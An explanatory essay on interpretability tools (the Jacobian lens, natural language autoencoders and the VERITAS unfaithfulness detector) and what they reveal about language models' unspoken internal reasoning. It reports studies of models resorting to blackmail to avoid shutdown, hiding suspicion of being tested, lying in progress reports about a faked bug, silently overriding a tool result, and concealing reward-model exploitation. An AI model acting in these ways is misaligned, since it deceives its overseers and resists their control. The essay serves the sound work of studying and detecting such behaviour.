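Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It reads the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to earlier layers often gives nonsense, because the network represents information differently there. The lens therefore first estimates how a state in an earlier layer usually affects the final one:

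$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian matrix, of how much a small change in each number of the first vector changes each number of the second. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and over a thousand passages of text. To read a particular state $h_\ell$, the researchers calculate

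$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives each token a score, and $\text{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and a researcher usually looks at the top few words.

The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one passage. When the key agent is about to write "red key", its internal state for red may also make "key" more likely. In other passages the same state might lead to "wine" or "traffic light", but it should usually make "red" itself more likely, so averaging leaves "red".

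In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The model copied the sentence and wrote nothing about arithmetic. But when the researchers read its internal states halfway through "crookedly", the top words included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the rest of "crookedly" replaced these words at the top.

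The lens also works outside Anthropic's models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies it to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens, an older method that leaves out $J_\ell$, showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single example, but anyone can repeat it.

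### Whether the network uses these words

A word could appear in a reading without affecting anything. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues edited the internal states. The lens gives each token a direction in the space of possible states, so they could measure how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions a state contained and swap the two amounts. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it named soccer, but after the swap it named rugby.

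This is partly expected, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words. Other parts of the internal state might have worked just as well. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's full representation of a concept and split it in two. One part, a combination of lens directions, made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance (how much it differs from case to case). Replacing this part with the corresponding part from another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

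Silent reasoning is a harder test, because the model never has to write the intermediate word. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider first. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction in its internal states for the "ant" direction, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "ant" direction contained a trace of "6".

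In longer calculations, several such steps appeared in the lens readings. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings in that order in Claude Opus 4.5. The lens also detected a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with one ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was in the reading before the model began that second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state changed the ending to "morning light", which shows that the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

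These edits often fail. In one test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in sixteen kinds of question, and the model gave the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Edits to number words worked least often. The network may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens directions may not match how it represents them.

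### What a reading can miss or overstate

A word can appear in a reading even when the model isn't using it for the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether they asked it to name the language or to continue the text. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal states, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

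The model can also use information that never appears in a reading. To break lines at a regular width, it has to keep track of how long each line is. Numbers almost never appeared in the readings while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. This is worrying for the key agent, because with a lot of practice at going to the nearer key, it might do so without "near" ever appearing in its readings.

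Writing out its reasoning seems to let a model put on the page some of what it would otherwise have to keep in its internal states as unspoken words. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, sparing those for the words the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this treatment reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

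The most useful readings for checking a trace are those that conflict with the text. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between policies, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then asked again, but started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became much more prominent in the readings than when they started the reply with its preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, so someone reading only the argument would have no reason to doubt it.

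In another experiment, the model worked as an email assistant and could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before the model had written anything, and in 71% of runs its written reasoning also called the situation a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, that figure fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The unspoken words therefore affected both what the model wrote and what it did. But it still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test only partly explained its good behaviour.

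### Asking a model about its internal states

Researchers can also ask a model to report its internal states, then check the report against a state they have set. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might inject a thought, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its internal states while it read the question. They tested 100 words, and the model named the right one in most trials. It did not write "lightning" in its reply before naming it as the injected thought, so the injection had not simply forced the word out.

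They also looked for the parts of the network that carried this information. Attention heads pass information from one token position to another. Disabling the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that best relayed lens directions reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. So the reports depended on the internal states and were not just guesses about what a model in this position might say.

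However, a model may be able to name a concept without being able to identify where it came from. When the researchers injected nothing but started the model's reply with a claim to have noticed a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant", which also ranked high in the lens reading of the prompt. The answer matched the model's internal state but was not evidence of an injection. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction for people, who can often report what they are attending to without knowing what caused it.

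### Unspoken words as inner speech

An agent's unspoken words look like a better candidate for inner speech than its written text because they are silent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the way some people "think in words" without saying them aloud.

They also do some of the same jobs. "Nine" stores an intermediate result, as "six" does for Munroe's person doing a long sum. Unspoken words can also help a model hold back a response. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing the "France" direction from earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France"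 when it was supposed to name a different country.

Training a model to reflect when questioned can also change what it does when nobody asks it to reflect, which parallels Vygotsky's claim that speech to others becomes a way of regulating oneself. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to reply with reflections on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for any reflection. In 27 cases where an agent had faked a software bug, they asked the model for a progress report and scored the report from 0 for an open admission to 1 for an outright lie. After the training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the readings of the model's internal states. When the researchers removed the directions for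 176 such words, the average rose to 0.22.

But the lens ranks the vocabulary for any internal state, so getting words back isn't evidence that the network is silently using language. One of the experiments suggests that it may not be. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the readings, and replacing the direction labelled "big" with the one labelled "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The "big" direction seems to represent the concept more than the English word, which is closer to Martínez-Manrique and Vicente's account of unsymbolized thinking.

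The readings also have no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a true thought about spiders or a confused one. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the network may organise these concepts in ways the lens can't detect.

Dehaene and Naccache compare the unspoken words with the "global neuronal workspace", their theory of how the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised systems at once. They find strong similarities, since the model can report these concepts and use each of them for many purposes. One difference they point out is that about 25 lens directions are active at a time, whereas people can keep three or four things in mind. Many of the 25 overlap in meaning, though, and further analysis found only one or two separate ideas in each layer. A more important difference is that brain activity can circulate and keep a thought going. A transformer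 has no such loop within a forward pass, so a longer line of thought has to continue through the text it writes.

The unspoken words are therefore the better candidate for short steps, and the written text for long plans.

### Turning internal states into sentences

A list of single words can't express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks to produce whole descriptions. The first, the verbalizer, receives an internal state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the state. Training reduces the average error,

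$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the states, so the descriptions cover far more than the lens does.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, as Jacob and colleagues' instructor and executor did. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

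The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Training did not make such errors much rarer. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check statements about the text the model had read, but they had no such check for statements about its reasoning, which a reader of traces needs most.

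In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the discrepancy or where its answer came from. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences through the network supported this.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the internal state, and applied that change to the model. The edit worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

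The method can miss things that are obvious in the text. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each response to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. It found signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. But on the blackmail test, the method detected the suspicion less often than the model stated it.

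Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. They have also released versions of their own method that others can test on open models.

### Detecting unfaithful traces

Reading every internal state by hand would be impractical, so a developer would want software to flag suspicious traces. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS on the Jacobian lens. It works in four steps:

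1. A language model reads a question and a finished chain of thought, and the software records its internal states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. Using pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question, the software finds the average difference between their states at each layer and each fifth of the text.
3. The lens identifies words that match these differences, such as "provided" and "assess".
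4. For a new chain of thought, a simple classifier uses how strongly its states match these words, where they match and how the match changes, to predict whether it is faithful.

Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Over five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with the model Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. Language models that judged only the text did worse still, but they were small, and a stronger judge might have done better.

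The scores ranged from about 0.63 on biomedical questions to over 0.85 on a set with misleading hints. When the researchers trained the detector on one set and tested it on another, the scores fell to 88–90% of their original level. At that rate, a score of 0.72 would fall to about 0.64 and lose more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

Other models wrote most of the chains of thought used in VERITAS, and Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 only read them, so the method doesn't quite compare a model's words with that model's own computation. The detector may therefore be picking up how a model's internal states respond when it reads unfaithful text. That could be useful, but it is only weak evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

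The detector also depends on its labels. In the set with hints, a text counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint that led to the answer, so the detector learns to detect both incomplete and false accounts. Experts labelled the texts in the other four sets and agreed closely with one another, but they could all have missed an influence that left no sign in the text.

Other detectors try to compare the text with the computation more directly. Wang and colleagues describe one by Shen and colleagues that maps the steps inside the network and compares them with the steps in the text.

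### The lack of an answer key

The lens has a direction only for concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not show up at all. VERITAS has the same limitation. The lens directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in internal states, beyond what random directions would. Much of the rest concerns grammar and other routine matters, and variance doesn't measure importance, but a habit such as going to the nearer key could be in the part the lens misses.

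Natural language autoencoders avoid both of these limits, but their descriptions contain more made-up content. None of the methods can be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows independently what a large network was computing. If editing a concept in the network's internal states changes its answer, that is good evidence that the concept mattered, but other things may have mattered too.

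When researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, they know part of what a reading of its internal states should show. One such model learned to exploit supposed biases in the software that scored its responses, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. With the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in its internal states even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and found neither word in a model without the hidden aim. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a layer near the middle of the network, its descriptions also mentioned the scoring software. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way up, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the scoring software that connected them. They could recognise this omission only because they already knew about the hidden aim.
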